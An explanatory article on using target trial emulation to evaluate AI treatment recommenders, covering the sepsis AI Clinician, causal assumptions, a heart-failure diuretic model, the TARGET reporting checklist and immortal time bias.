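# Target trial emulation as a check on AI treatment recommendations

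## What is a target trial, and why would a treatment recommender need one?

A target trial is the randomised trial that researchers would run, if they could, to answer a causal question, such as whether one drug prevents more deaths than another. Often they cannot run it because it would take years or because no ethics committee would approve assigning the treatments at random. But hospitals and insurers hold records on millions of people who received one treatment or the other in ordinary care. Target trial emulation means designing an analysis of those records to follow the target trial's protocol as closely as the records allow. Epidemiologists developed the method to study drugs and operations. It can also help check a newer kind of claim, that a model trained on medical records can choose treatments better than doctors do.

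### A model that chooses doses

A treatment recommender is a model, learned from data, that maps a patient's recorded features to a suggested treatment. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) described an early one, the AI Clinician. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluid into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) described the right balance between the two as still a matter of debate.

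Komorowski's team started from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings, which served as the "states" a patient could be in. Fluid and vasopressor each had five dose levels, giving 25 possible combinations per block. From the records, the team counted how often each combination led from one state to another, and they scored survival as +100 and death as −100. They then used reinforcement learning, a family of methods for finding the actions that bring the highest long-run score, to pick the best-scoring combination for each state, so the finished model is in effect a lookup table from states to doses.

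No patient in the study received treatment on the model's advice. The team tested the model on the records of 79,073 other admissions, to 128 American hospitals, and estimated a score of 84.5 for its doses against 56.9 for the doctors'. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors gave roughly the doses the model would have suggested. Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the model's choices were on average reliably better than the clinicians', but wrote that the system would need clinical trials.

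The mortality finding illustrates why recommending differs from predicting. A model may correctly predict that patients on high doses of vasopressor die more often, because doctors give high doses to the sickest. Observing who dies is enough to check that prediction. But withholding the drug because of this pattern could kill people. Recommending a dose means claiming that this patient would do better on it than on another, and the patient only ever gets one of them. Mortality may have been low among patients whose doses matched the model's because of those doses. It may equally have been low because these were straightforward cases, in which any doctor and any model would choose the same treatment. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) argues more generally that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons the record captures only in part,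 and that a policy's good score on historical data is no evidence that it will improve care.

A patient has recorded features $X$, receives treatment $A$ and has outcome $Y$, with higher values better. The potential outcome $Y^a$ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment $a$, whether or not they received it. With two treatments, labelled 0 and 1, every patient has a $Y^0$ and a $Y^1$, but the records contain at most one of them. The propensity score, $e(x) = P(A=1 \mid X=x)$, is the probability that a patient with features $x$ received treatment 1, so it summarises what doctors actually did. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a treatment $\pi(x)$ to each patient, and its value, $V(\pi) = E[Y^{\pi(X)}]$, is the average outcome if everyone in the population got the treatment it assigns. Off-policy evaluation estimates $V(\pi)$ from records of patients whose treatment followed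 some other policy, here the doctors' own habits. Analysts can model the outcome under each treatment, or they can weight each patient whose treatment matched $\pi$'s choice by the inverse of the probability that a patient with their features would receive it. The AI Clinician's 84.5 was calculated by weighting. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches.

Policy value is a less demanding standard than it may seem. In *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) argue that a recommender need not estimate the right effect for each individual, which nobody can hope to do, as long as following its advice would improve average outcomes over current practice. It may also defer to the doctor where the evidence is thin. The value of current practice is easy to calculate because it is the average recorded outcome. The difficulty is in estimating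 what the average outcome would have been if the model had been in use.

### Writing the trial down first

The idea of using records to mimic an experiment dates from the mid-20th century, and in 1986 the epidemiologist James Robins extended it to treatments that change over time, according to *Development of the TrAnsparent ReportinG of observational studies Emulating a Target trial*. Hernán and Robins (2016) turned it into an explicit procedure for large databases in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, observing that researchers had long emulated trials implicitly but rarely specified which trial. *The Target Trial Framework for Causal Inference From Observational Data* (Hernán, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps, which are specifying the protocol of the hypothetical trial and then trying to emulate it with the data. The protocol has seven components, which Hernán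 and Robins illustrated with a trial of hormone therapy and breast cancer.

| Component | What it fixes | In the hormone therapy trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who may enter, judged only on facts known at entry | Women within 5 years of menopause, between 2005 and 2010, with no history of cancer and no hormone therapy in the past 2 years |
| Treatment strategies | What each group does, and for how long | Take no hormone therapy; or start estrogen plus progestin and stay on it unless a blood clot, heart attack or cancer intervenes |
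| Assignment | How people come to be in one group or the other | At random, with participants aware of their group |
| Start and end of follow-up | When researchers begin and stop counting outcomes | From randomisation until breast cancer, death, loss to follow-up or 5 years, whichever comes first |
| Outcome | Which event counts | An oncologist's diagnosis of breast cancer within 5 years |
| Causal contrast | Which effect the trial estimates | The effect of assignment to a strategy (intention-to-treat) and the effect of actually following it (per-protocol) |
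| Analysis plan | How the data become an estimate | Compare 5-year risks, adjusting for factors linked to dropping out and, for the per-protocol effect, to abandoning the strategy |

To emulate this trial in an insurance database, researchers find women who meet the entry criteria. They put those who started the combined therapy in one group and those who started nothing in the other, and leave out those who started estrogen alone. A billing record may show that a woman had a mammogram but not the result, in which case researchers can't emulate a trial that excludes women with breast calcifications. They then have to decide whether a slightly different trial that admits those women would still answer a useful question.

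*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry* states that when a target trial is emulated explicitly, the only unavoidable difference is how people come to their treatment. The trial assigns treatment at random, whereas the treatments in the records were decided in clinical practice.

Gutman and colleagues extended the idea to recommenders under the name "Target Recommendation System". Before anyone fits a model, the developers and clinicians agree on the decision, when it arises, which patients it concerns, what information is available then, and which outcome matters. This step is at least as necessary for evaluating a recommender as for comparing drugs, because asking whether one drug is better than another nearly specifies a trial, while asking whether a model is good could refer to many different trials with different answers.

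### The four conditions

A trial with random assignment and full adherence secures by design most of what a causal conclusion needs. An emulation has to assume it. For a single decision the assumptions are these:

- Exchangeability, $Y^a \perp A \mid X$ for each treatment $a$: among patients with the same recorded features, those who got a treatment and those who did not have the same distribution of potential outcomes.
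- Positivity, $P(A=a \mid X=x) > 0$ for every treatment under comparison and every $x$ that occurs in the population: each kind of patient had some chance of getting each treatment.
- Consistency, $Y = Y^a$ whenever $A = a$: the outcome on record for a person who got a treatment is their potential outcome under that treatment as defined.
- No interference, $Y_i(a_i, a_j) = Y_i(a_i)$ for any two patients $i$ and $j$: one person's treatment does not change another person's outcome.

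A short derivation shows what work each of them does. The aim is to replace $V(\pi)$, which contains outcomes nobody saw, with something the records do contain:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_x E[Y^{\pi(x)} \mid X=x]\,P(X=x)$$
$$= \sum_x E[Y^{\pi(x)} \mid A=\pi(x), X=x]\,P(X=x)$$
$$= \sum_x E[Y \mid A=\pi(x), X=x]\,P(X=x)$$

Assuming no interference, the first line can refer to a patient's outcome under a treatment without specifying everyone else's treatment. Exchangeability justifies the second line, which uses the patients who actually received the policy's choice to represent all patients with the same features. Positivity guarantees that such patients exist; without them, the average in that line is undefined. Consistency then allows their potential outcomes to be replaced with their recorded outcomes.

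*Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, gives a small example in which 69% of heart transplant patients were in critical condition at the start, against 43% of the others. The transplanted group therefore died more often, even though the transplants made no difference to average risk. Comparing critical patients only with other critical patients recovers the true answer of no effect. But if the surgeons also preferred non-smokers and nobody recorded who smoked, the critical patients who got a heart would differ from those who did not. The comparison would be wrong again, and the recorded data would not reveal the error.

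No data can confirm exchangeability, because an analyst would have to compare the outcomes of people who got treatment $a$ with the outcomes that the other patients would have had under $a$, which nobody can observe. Checking that the groups look alike after adjustment does not help much, because such checks cover only measured factors, as Noma (2026) points out in *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE*. A larger database does not help much either. Gutman and colleagues note that an unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and outcome (hidden confounding) can bias an estimate no matter how many patients are included.

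Positivity is the easiest condition to check. With a few coarse categories, analysts can count the patients on each treatment in each category. With 48 variables, almost every patient is unique, so analysts model the propensity score and look for values near 0 or 1. This describes the sample but doesn't prove that positivity holds, as Noma also warns. Each feature that analysts add to make exchangeability more believable also splits the patients into smaller groups, some of which will have had only one treatment.

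Data are less useful for checking the remaining two assumptions, consistency and no interference. For consistency, Gutman and colleagues ask for a check that the database accurately records who got which treatment, which an audit can provide. But judging whether "surgery" meant the same operation in two hospitals requires people who know the hospitals. For interference, they suggest asking whether the disease is contagious and whether the treatment is plentiful enough that giving it to one patient does not take it from another. Patient records will rarely answer these two questions, because both are about the setting.

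### When the decision comes round again

The AI Clinician chooses a dose every four hours, up to 18 times per patient in its training data, and each dose changes the readings that the next choice depends on. The conditions must therefore be stated for a sequence of decisions. Let $A_k$ be the treatment at decision $k$, and let $H_k$ be the history at that decision, meaning all features recorded so far and all earlier treatments. Let $\bar a = (a_1, \dots, a_K)$ be a whole course of treatments and $\bar a_{k-1}$ its first $k-1$ steps.

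Sequential exchangeability means that, given the history, the doctor's next choice is independent of how the patient would fare under any course of treatment. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) writes this as $Y^{\bar a} \perp A_k \mid H_k$ at every $k$. *Backward Bayesian Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) has a stronger version, in which the choice is also independent of the features the patient would go on to have. A policy that reacts to later readings requires this stronger version. Sequential consistency means that if a patient received the course $\bar a$, then $Y = Y^{\bar a}$ and each intermediate reading satisfies $X_k = X_k^{\bar a_{k-1}}$. The formula for no interference is the same as before, with whole courses in place of single treatments.

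Sequential positivity means that $P(A_k = a_k \mid H_k) > 0$ for each treatment and each history that can arise. This is more than we need to judge a single policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a narrower condition, target-policy positivity, which requires only that the treatments the policy might assign occur among people with the relevant history.

Reinforcement learning papers often assume a Markov model, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Zhao warns against mistaking this assumption for a solution to confounding, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the similar point that compressing a history into a state is no substitute for exchangeability. If anything, compression makes exchangeability harder to satisfy. An evaluation that adjusts only for the AI Clinician's 750 states needs exchangeability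 to hold within each state. If the clustering put two patients in the same state, a difference between them that was present in the 48 variables, and that their doctors acted on, can still confound the comparison. This follows from the definitions; Komorowski's team did not report finding it.

### What a protocol can repair

A trial protocol addresses errors that come from how researchers arrange observational data, but not those that come from information the data lack. *Identifying and avoiding design-related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from the timing of eligibility, treatment assignment and follow-up. It also describes the best-known case, a 1996 study that found less heart disease among women already taking hormone therapy than among women who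 were not. Women whom the therapy had harmed early on were less likely to be in the user group when follow-up began. In 2008 Hernán and others reanalysed the same data, comparing women who were starting the therapy with women who were not, and found a higher risk among those who started, as a randomised trial had by then. Writing down the target trial reveals the error in the 1996 design, because no trial could randomise women to have already been taking a drug for years.

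Emulating a target trial cannot supply information missing from the records. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, list confounding, measurement error and missing data as problems that remain after a correct emulation. Fu (2023), in *Target Trial Emulation to Improve Causal Inference from Observational Data*, also says that emulation does not directly solve confounding. Habli and colleagues give an example from the kind of treatment the AI Clinician recommends. Patients lose fluid in ways that no device records, so the model may suggest more fluid for someone who the doctor at the bedside can see already has too much. Where doctors held back fluid for that reason, the records show the low dose and the outcome but not the reason. A protocol could define sepsis perfectly and fix the hour of every decision, and the doctor's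 observation would still be missing. A protocol can, however, improve future records. Hernán and Robins suggest that investigators with a say in what a database collects should write the target trial first and use it to decide which items to record.

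## How would one write the trial protocol for a recommender's advice?

Developers usually want to know whether their model would help patients, and several trials could answer this. Gutman and colleagues worked through a case that shows why the choice of trial matters. Heart failure makes some hospital patients retain fluid, so doctors give them diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove more of it. Sometimes the kidneys then start to fail. The doctor can reduce the diuretic to protect the kidneys, or maintain or increase it to relieve the heart, and no clear guideline favours either. Suppose a model advises doctors on this choice.

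### Treatment effect, policy value and the effect of advice

The trial could estimate how much better patients do on the treatment the model recommends than on the alternative. With two treatments labelled 0 and 1, this treatment effect is $E[Y^{\pi(X)} - Y^{1-\pi(X)}]$.

A hospital might care more about how much average outcomes would change if every patient got the model's choice. This change is the policy value minus the average outcome under current practice, $V(\pi) - E[Y] = E[Y^{\pi(X)} - Y]$. A patient whose doctor would have made the same choice adds nothing to this difference.

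In practice, though, the hospital would show the advice to a doctor, who may ignore it. Let $D(1)$ be the treatment the doctor chooses after seeing the advice and $D(0)$ the treatment they choose without it. The effect of showing the advice is $E[Y^{D(1)} - Y^{D(0)}]$.

These can be very different numbers. Suppose the recommended treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points, and doctors already choose it for 800 patients in 1,000. Following the model everywhere would change the treatment of the other 200 and produce 20 more recoveries, a gain of 2 points. If doctors who see the advice accept it for half of those 200 and change nothing else, the gain is 1 point. A developer could therefore report a gain of 10, 2 or 1 points for the same model. Showing doctors the advice can also help patients more than following it everywhere would, if the model is sometimes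 wrong and doctors can tell when.

An ordinary randomised trial measures the treatment effect. Researchers assign patients at random to one diuretic strategy or the other and record what the model would have recommended for each patient. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) describes two designs for measuring policy value. In the first, the rule determines treatment in one group and a random draw determines it in another. In the second, researchers randomise treatment for everyone, then estimate the policy value from the patients whose assigned treatment matched the rule's choice. A single trial of the second design can therefore measure both the treatment effect and the policy value. To compare the policy with doctors' own choices, researchers also need a group whom doctors treat as usual.

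Neither design shows what happens when a doctor sees the advice. Researchers have to randomise the advice itself to find that out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes randomising it case by case, with a human making every final decision. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) recommends comparing hospitals that use a prediction model with hospitals that decide as before. Gutman and colleagues call a field trial with and without recommendations the "ultimate test" of a system like theirs.

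The choice between randomising cases and randomising doctors matters because doctors change as they get used to a tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) divides the effect of advice into two parts. The immediate effect is the difference between seeing advice for the first time and never having seen it. The habituation effect is the difference between having had advice all along and seeing it for the first time. Together they make up the effect of using the tool everywhere instead of nowhere. A tool may help at first and later do harm, for example because doctors stop questioning it, or tire of it and ignore it even when it is right.

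If researchers randomise each case to be decided with or without the advice, most doctors soon have some experience of it, so their unassisted decisions no longer represent practice without the tool. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this biases the usual estimate whenever outcomes steadily improve or worsen with exposure. Randomising doctors to see the advice always or never avoids the bias, and staggering their start dates lets researchers separate the advice's immediate effect from the effect of getting used to it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with repeated exposure.

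Records made before a recommender existed cannot support an emulation of any advice trial, because no doctor in them saw its advice, which violates the positivity condition. At best they support an estimate of the treatment effect or of the policy value, which describes what would happen if doctors followed the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) directly examined the difference between giving doctors advice and having them always follow it, using the quality of decisions in place of patient outcomes. Clinicians worked through four written sepsis cases, with AI advice on all but one. The investigators compared the quality of the clinicians' decisions with simulated scores for always following the AI.

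Once a recommender is in use, the comparison group becomes less clear. *A comprehensive framework for the evaluation of individual treatment rules* (Grolleau, Petit and Porcher, 2022) distinguishes a new rule, which nobody in the data follows, from a partially implemented one, which doctors already apply to some patients whom the data do not identify. In the second case, usual care already includes some use of the rule, so comparing the rule with usual care would understate the benefit of a good rule.

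### From protocol components to questions for developers

In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) argue that every component of the protocol except the analysis plan helps to define the estimand, the exact causal quantity a study aims to estimate. The table below turns all seven components into questions for a recommender's developers. The questions are inferences from the framework, not a published standard. The last column lists Gutman and colleagues' choices in the same order; its entries for assignment and causal contrast are inferences from the quantity they estimated.

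| Component | Question for the developers | Answer for the diuretic model |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | For which patients, and at what moment, would someone consult the model? | Patients admitted mainly for heart failure whose blood creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, has risen by more than 0.3 mg/dl since admission |
| Treatment strategies | What does the doctor do with each possible output, including no recommendation, and what happens in the comparison group? | Reduce the diuretic, or maintain or increase it, as the model recommends; treat as usual if it defers. The comparison is usual care |
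| Assignment | Would the trial randomise patients, doctors or hospitals? | Patients, to the model's policy or to usual care |
| Start and end of follow-up | When does the model give its output, and what information exists by then? | From the first laboratory result showing the rise, with 48 hours for the treatment decision, to the last creatinine reading within a week |
| Outcome | Which result should the advice improve, and do clinicians accept it as meaningful? | The share of the creatinine rise that has reversed |
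| Causal contrast | Is the claim about a treatment, a policy or the display of advice? | Policy value compared with current practice |
| Analysis plan | How will the developers estimate the answer, and on which patients whom the model has not learned from? | Weighted and doubly robust estimates on 530 hospital stays kept out of training |

The treatment strategies need the most detail, and "follow the model" is too vague. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, a review that recommends target trial emulation for AI-guided care, notes that researchers must define both the model and the action it triggers, such as escalating care after an alert. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide. Under its protocol, patients should stop taking the drug if they have serious side effects. A patient who stops for that reason has followed the protocol,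 but one who stops because they dislike the doctor has not. Likewise, if a doctor refuses to cut the diuretic because the patient is struggling to breathe, whether the doctor has followed the strategy depends on which exceptions the protocol allows.

Adherence also links policy value to the effect of advice. A trial could show some doctors the model's advice, with instructions to follow it, while others practise as usual. The effect of assignment is the effect of showing the advice with those instructions, whether or not doctors follow it. The per-protocol effect, which is the effect if every doctor complied, is the gain in policy value. Hernán and colleagues warn that estimating it only from patients whose doctors complied is generally invalid without adjustment for factors that affect the outcome. The AI Clinician's mortality finding has a similar weakness.

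*Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care* describes a trial of when to change intubated patients' care, in which researchers would enrol only patients for whom neither an early nor a delayed change is clearly harmful. A similar eligibility rule for a recommender would exclude the easy cases, in which the model and every doctor agree and the advice makes no difference.

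Some patients become eligible more than once, for example if doctors reconsider a treatment every day. Researchers can then emulate a new trial each day and pool the results. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (Gervasoni, De Bus and colleagues, 2026) shows that different ways of pooling estimate different average effects. In the paper's example, 10 patients are eligible on the first occasion and 6 on the second. Suppose the treatment adds 2 points to the outcome on the first occasion and 10 on the second. The average effect is 6 points if each occasion gets equal weight, but 5 if each eligible patient does. Developers of a recommender that gives daily advice would have to choose between these averages before seeing the estimates.

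### The Target Recommendation System

Gutman and colleagues' Target Recommendation System is the closest published framework to a trial protocol for recommenders. It has four preconditions:

- **A single decision at a well-defined time.** The model can use only information that exists by then. Fixing the time also limits the search for confounders to what the doctor could have known.
- **A small number of treatments, each suitable in principle for most of the patients.** With many treatments, some will have too few patients to learn from.
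- **No settled guideline.** If doctors all follow the same rule, similar patients get the same treatment and the records contain no comparison.
- **A well-defined outcome that clinicians consider meaningful.**

The AI Clinician would not meet these standards, because it chose among many doses and made that choice repeatedly for each patient. Gutman and colleagues hope to extend their framework to sequences of decisions, but note that each further decision leaves less overlap between patients' histories.

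If the preconditions hold, the developers and clinicians also write down who will use the system and how the advice will appear. If they do not, the team can redefine the decision, drop some treatments or narrow the population. It may also conclude that the task is not feasible, which Gutman and colleagues call an exit point.

Developers may also have to stop because of problems with the data. Clinicians list the factors that influenced past treatment decisions and identify those that also affect the outcome. If an important factor was not recorded and has no good substitute, the developers must obtain the missing data or use a completely different analysis. They should also stop and reconsider if the two treatment groups' propensity score ranges do not overlap at all, because then there is probably no statistical method that can produce reliable recommendations.

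Redefining the question can make the results less reliable if the developers have already looked at the data. *Sample splitting for valid statistical inference in target trial emulations* (2026) explains that if researchers refine a protocol and estimate its effect with the same data, the usual 95% confidence intervals may no longer contain the true value 95% of the time. Researchers can avoid this by settling the protocol on one part of the data and estimating the effect on another. Keeping test patients separate, as Gutman's team did, should give similar protection as long as nobody revises the question after seeing those patients' results.

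The framework also has developers rehearse the analysis with simulated outcomes. They keep the real patients and treatments but invent the outcomes, so they know the true value of every policy. In the diuretic case, the average doubly robust estimate for one policy was −0.442 against a true value of −0.432, on a scale where lower is better. This suggests that there were enough records for the method to work. The rehearsal can't show whether hidden confounding affects the real data, because the invented outcomes depended only on recorded features and random noise.

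### When the model should defer

Let $\tau(x) = E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X=x]$ be the average effect of treatment 1 over treatment 0 among patients with features $x$. The developers estimate it as $\hat\tau(x)$, with a lower bound $\underline\tau(x)$ and an upper bound $\overline\tau(x)$. They also estimate the propensity score, $\hat e(x)$, and choose limits $\eta_l$ and $\eta_h$ for it. Writing $\bot$ for deferral, the policy is

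$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} \bot & \text{if } \hat e(x) < \eta_l \text{ or } \hat e(x) > \eta_h \\ \bot & \text{if } \underline\tau(x) \le 0 \le \overline\tau(x) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise, if } \hat\tau(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The first line covers patients who nearly always get the same treatment. The records contain little evidence of how they would fare on the alternative, and their doctors probably don't need advice. The second line covers patients for whom the uncertainty interval contains zero, so either treatment could be better. The interval can allow for both the limited number of patients and an assumed amount of hidden confounding. Developers set both allowances and may accept more uncertainty to defer less often.

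To calculate the value of such a policy, Gutman and colleagues assume that doctors treat the deferred patients as they always have:

$$V(\pi) = E[Y^{\pi(X)} \mid \pi(X) \neq \bot]\,P(\pi(X) \neq \bot) + E[Y \mid \pi(X) = \bot]\,P(\pi(X) = \bot)$$

Subtracting the average outcome under current practice removes the deferred patients:

$$V(\pi) - E[Y] = P(\pi(X) \neq \bot)\; E[Y^{\pi(X)} - Y \mid \pi(X) \neq \bot]$$

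The overall gain is therefore the share of patients who get a recommendation multiplied by their average gain. If a model improves the outcome by 20 points when it gives a recommendation but defers on nine patients in ten, the overall gain is 2 points. Developers should report both how often the model defers and the average gain when it does not.

### The diuretic model on real data

Gutman's team spent several months defining the problem with clinicians and watched them treat patients. The data covered 2004 to 2015 at one large university medical centre, where 2,157 hospital stays met the criteria. The models used about 200 covariates, including laboratory results, other medicines and earlier admissions. According to the team, the hospital's records contained every factor that the clinicians said might affect their decisions.

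The outcome was the percentage of the creatinine rise that had reversed by the last reading within a week. If creatinine was 1.2 at admission, 1.8 at the decision and 1.5 at the last reading, half the rise had reversed and the score was 50%. If it climbed to 2.1 instead, the score was −50%. The measure is noisy, with an average of about 20% and a standard deviation of about 150 percentage points. The last reading may come on day two for one patient and day seven for another, whereas a trial protocol would normally set a fixed day.

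Most of the models predicted each patient's creatinine under both options and recommended the option with the better prediction. The team evaluated them on the 530 test stays, 461 of which had propensity scores in the overlap region, from 0.21 to 0.9. The table gives some of the estimated policy values. Ridge is a form of linear regression, and XGBoost and BART combine many decision trees.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted estimate |
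|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 45.8% | 43.8% |
| XGBoost | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Reduce the diuretic for everyone | 37.6% | 41.6% |
| Doctors' actual decisions | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| BART | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Maintain or increase it for everyone | 13.4% | 13.3% |

The two best models appear to roughly double the doctors' score. When the team resampled the test data 10,000 times, Ridge scored higher than the doctors in 9,972 rounds and XGBoost in 9,850. Resampling measures only the uncertainty from having few patients, and the comparison assumes that the four causal conditions hold. The team also compared nine learned policies on the same stays, so the best score may be partly due to luck.

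The comparison with reducing the diuretic for everyone is less favourable. Ridge beat this rule in 8,058 of the rounds and XGBoost in 6,339, and neither advantage was statistically significant. The study therefore does not establish that tailoring the dose to the patient is better for kidney function than giving everyone the same instruction. The two models also produced different estimates of who would benefit. The correlation between their estimated effects was only 0.22 on the training data, and low correlation between models is a warning sign according to Gutman and colleagues' own guidance.

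The team bases its argument for tailoring treatment on estimates of how often each policy would lead to readmission for heart failure within 30 days. XGBoost did better than current care, while reducing the diuretic for everyone did worse. Ridge, which had the best kidney score, did about as badly as that simple rule. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that some patients may have died before they could be readmitted. Hernán and colleagues would have researchers decide how to handle such deaths when defining the causal contrast, for example by counting death and readmission as a single outcome.

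The values in the table come from a version of the policy that deferred only on patients outside the overlap region. With the uncertainty rule added, the policy deferred on another 139 patients. (The paper reports this as 139 of 481, although its overlap region contains 461.) The rule allowed for slight hidden confounding but not for sampling error, and even that left the better treatment in doubt for about three in ten of the patients who would otherwise have received a recommendation.

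Gutman and colleagues also admit that their definition of treatment violates one of their assumptions. The option to "increase" combines two treatments, raising the dose and leaving it unchanged. They justify the grouping by saying that both prioritise the heart, and they plan to analyse three separate options. Until then, the estimated effect is an average over the two treatments in whatever mixture past doctors used. Future doctors who respond to the same advice with a different mixture could get different results.

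### What the TARGET checklist covers

In September 2025, Cashin and colleagues published the TARGET statement in both *BMJ* and *JAMA*. It is a 21-item checklist for reporting studies that explicitly emulate a target trial. Its central items come in pairs, with one item on each part of the target trial's protocol and another on how the study emulated that part.

The checklist was not written specifically for AI, but several items would make a recommender's developers disclose important details. They must describe the treatment strategies fully enough for someone else to carry them out. For a recommender, this should mean identifying the version of the model, its inputs, its deferral limits and the reasons for which a doctor may overrule it. If the comparison is usual care, they must explain what that involved. They must also report:

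- how they assigned patients in the records to each strategy, and when follow-up began;
- which variables they adjusted for, and why they consider those sufficient;
- how many patients they assessed, found eligible and assigned to each strategy;
- how much data was missing;
- the results of every sensitivity analysis, including those that tested their assumptions;
- whether they registered the study, and whether others can obtain the data and code.

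For the diuretic model, these items would cover the merged treatment option, the 69 test stays outside the overlap region, and the reasons to believe the records captured every confounder.

Cashin and colleagues state that they did not design the checklist to assess a study's quality or risk of bias, for which other tools exist. Developers can honestly report that they assumed no hidden confounding, and the assumption can still be false. The checklist also covers only emulations of trials that randomise individuals to parallel groups, so it does not cover a trial that randomises whole hospitals to show or withhold advice.

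*Clinical Impact of NOTCH3 Variant Location After First Stroke in CADASIL* shows that following the TARGET guideline can guarantee little. The study compared patients with mutations in different parts of one gene that causes CADASIL, an inherited disease that leads to strokes. The investigators say they followed the guideline, and their table has one column for the target trial and one for the observational data. Both columns give the treatment strategy as "Change the NOTCH3 mutation" and the assignment procedure as "Randomized". But the patients were born with their mutations, and nobody had assigned them at random.

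## Were the data arranged in the order in which decisions were made?

In a randomised trial, once a patient meets the entry criteria, the researchers assign a treatment and start counting outcomes. This moment is called time zero. Records of ordinary care contain no such obvious starting point, so analysts have to choose one afterwards, when they can already see what happened to everybody. If they put eligibility, assignment and the start of follow-up at different times, a useless treatment can appear to save lives. The way developers sort records into time steps can introduce a similar fault into a treatment recommender, and the usual tests of the model will not detect it.

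### Surviving long enough to be treated

Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 patients with the same disease, and 200 of them die in the first week. On day 7 the doctors pick 400 of the 800 survivors at random and give them a drug that does nothing. By day 28, 40 of these patients have died, and so have 40 of the 400 survivors who didn't get the drug. An analyst who compares everyone who ever got the drug with everyone who never did finds 40 deaths among 400 treated patients (10%) and 240 among 600 untreated patients (40%), so the drug appears to have cut mortality by three-quarters.

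The error is that patients had to survive the first week to enter the treated group, so all 200 early deaths were counted in the untreated group. Epidemiologists call that week immortal time. *Evaluation of Time-related Bias With Non-user Control* distinguishes two ways of mishandling it, counting it as time on treatment and leaving it out of the analysis. In this example, the 200 deaths stay in the untreated group either way.

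Immortal time can change a study's result substantially. Hansford and colleagues describe researchers who used the same data to estimate the effect of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in several ways. Each analysis produced a hazard ratio, the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in the other. An analysis with immortal time gave a ratio of 0.56, an apparent reduction of nearly half. When the timing was aligned as in a trial, the ratio was 1.12, and its confidence interval included 1, which would mean no effect.

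In the invented example, the simplest fix is to start follow-up on day 7 and compare only patients who were alive then. Mortality is then 10% in both groups. This result applies only to patients who have survived a week, but a doctor might want to know at admission whether to plan on giving the drug by day 7. For that question, all 1,000 patients are eligible, and their records fit both plans during the first week.

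Hansford and colleagues explain a method for such cases called clone-censor-weight. The analyst copies every patient into both groups, so the 200 early deaths count in both. On day 7 the analyst stops following the 400 copies in each group whose treatment no longer fits the plan. Each of the 400 remaining copies then counts as two patients, because half of the survivors got the drug. With the 40 later deaths in each group counted twice, each group has 200 + 2 × 40 = 280 deaths, or 28%, and the drug again makes no difference.

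The weights are easy to get right here because the doctors chose at random. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, doubts that this is as easy in practice. Older patients change treatment because of falls, infections or cognitive decline, and if the records capture these poorly, the patients who remain cannot represent those the analyst stopped following. Vart also points out that there is often no single moment when treated and untreated patients were both being considered for the treatment. Aligning time zero perfectly can even leave nobody to study. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* gives the example of comparing scientists who won a Nobel Prize with those who did not. If follow-up started on the day each scientist published the discovery, nobody would have won the prize yet.

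For a recommender, time zero is when the model would give its advice. In the diuretic study by Gutman and colleagues, doctors had 48 hours from that moment to decide. If analysts classified patients by what eventually happened to their dose, a patient who died within those 48 hours, before any change, would look like someone whose doctor chose to maintain the dose. These early deaths would then count against maintaining it.

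Sepsis datasets can contain immortal time for a different reason. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) used intensive-care records from up to 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to up to 52 hours after it. Such data exclude anyone who died or went home before developing sepsis. Every included patient was therefore certain to survive until onset, whatever treatment they received before it, and no doctor treating them then could have known that they would develop sepsis. The size of any resulting bias would depend on how many similar patients died or recovered first.

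### Hormone therapy and heart disease

The 1996 study that found less heart disease among hormone users drew on the Nurses' Health Study, which sent American nurses a questionnaire every two years. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) updated the analysis to cover 70,533 women past menopause. Current hormone users had 39% fewer major coronary events than women who had never used hormones, after adjustment for smoking, weight and other risk factors.

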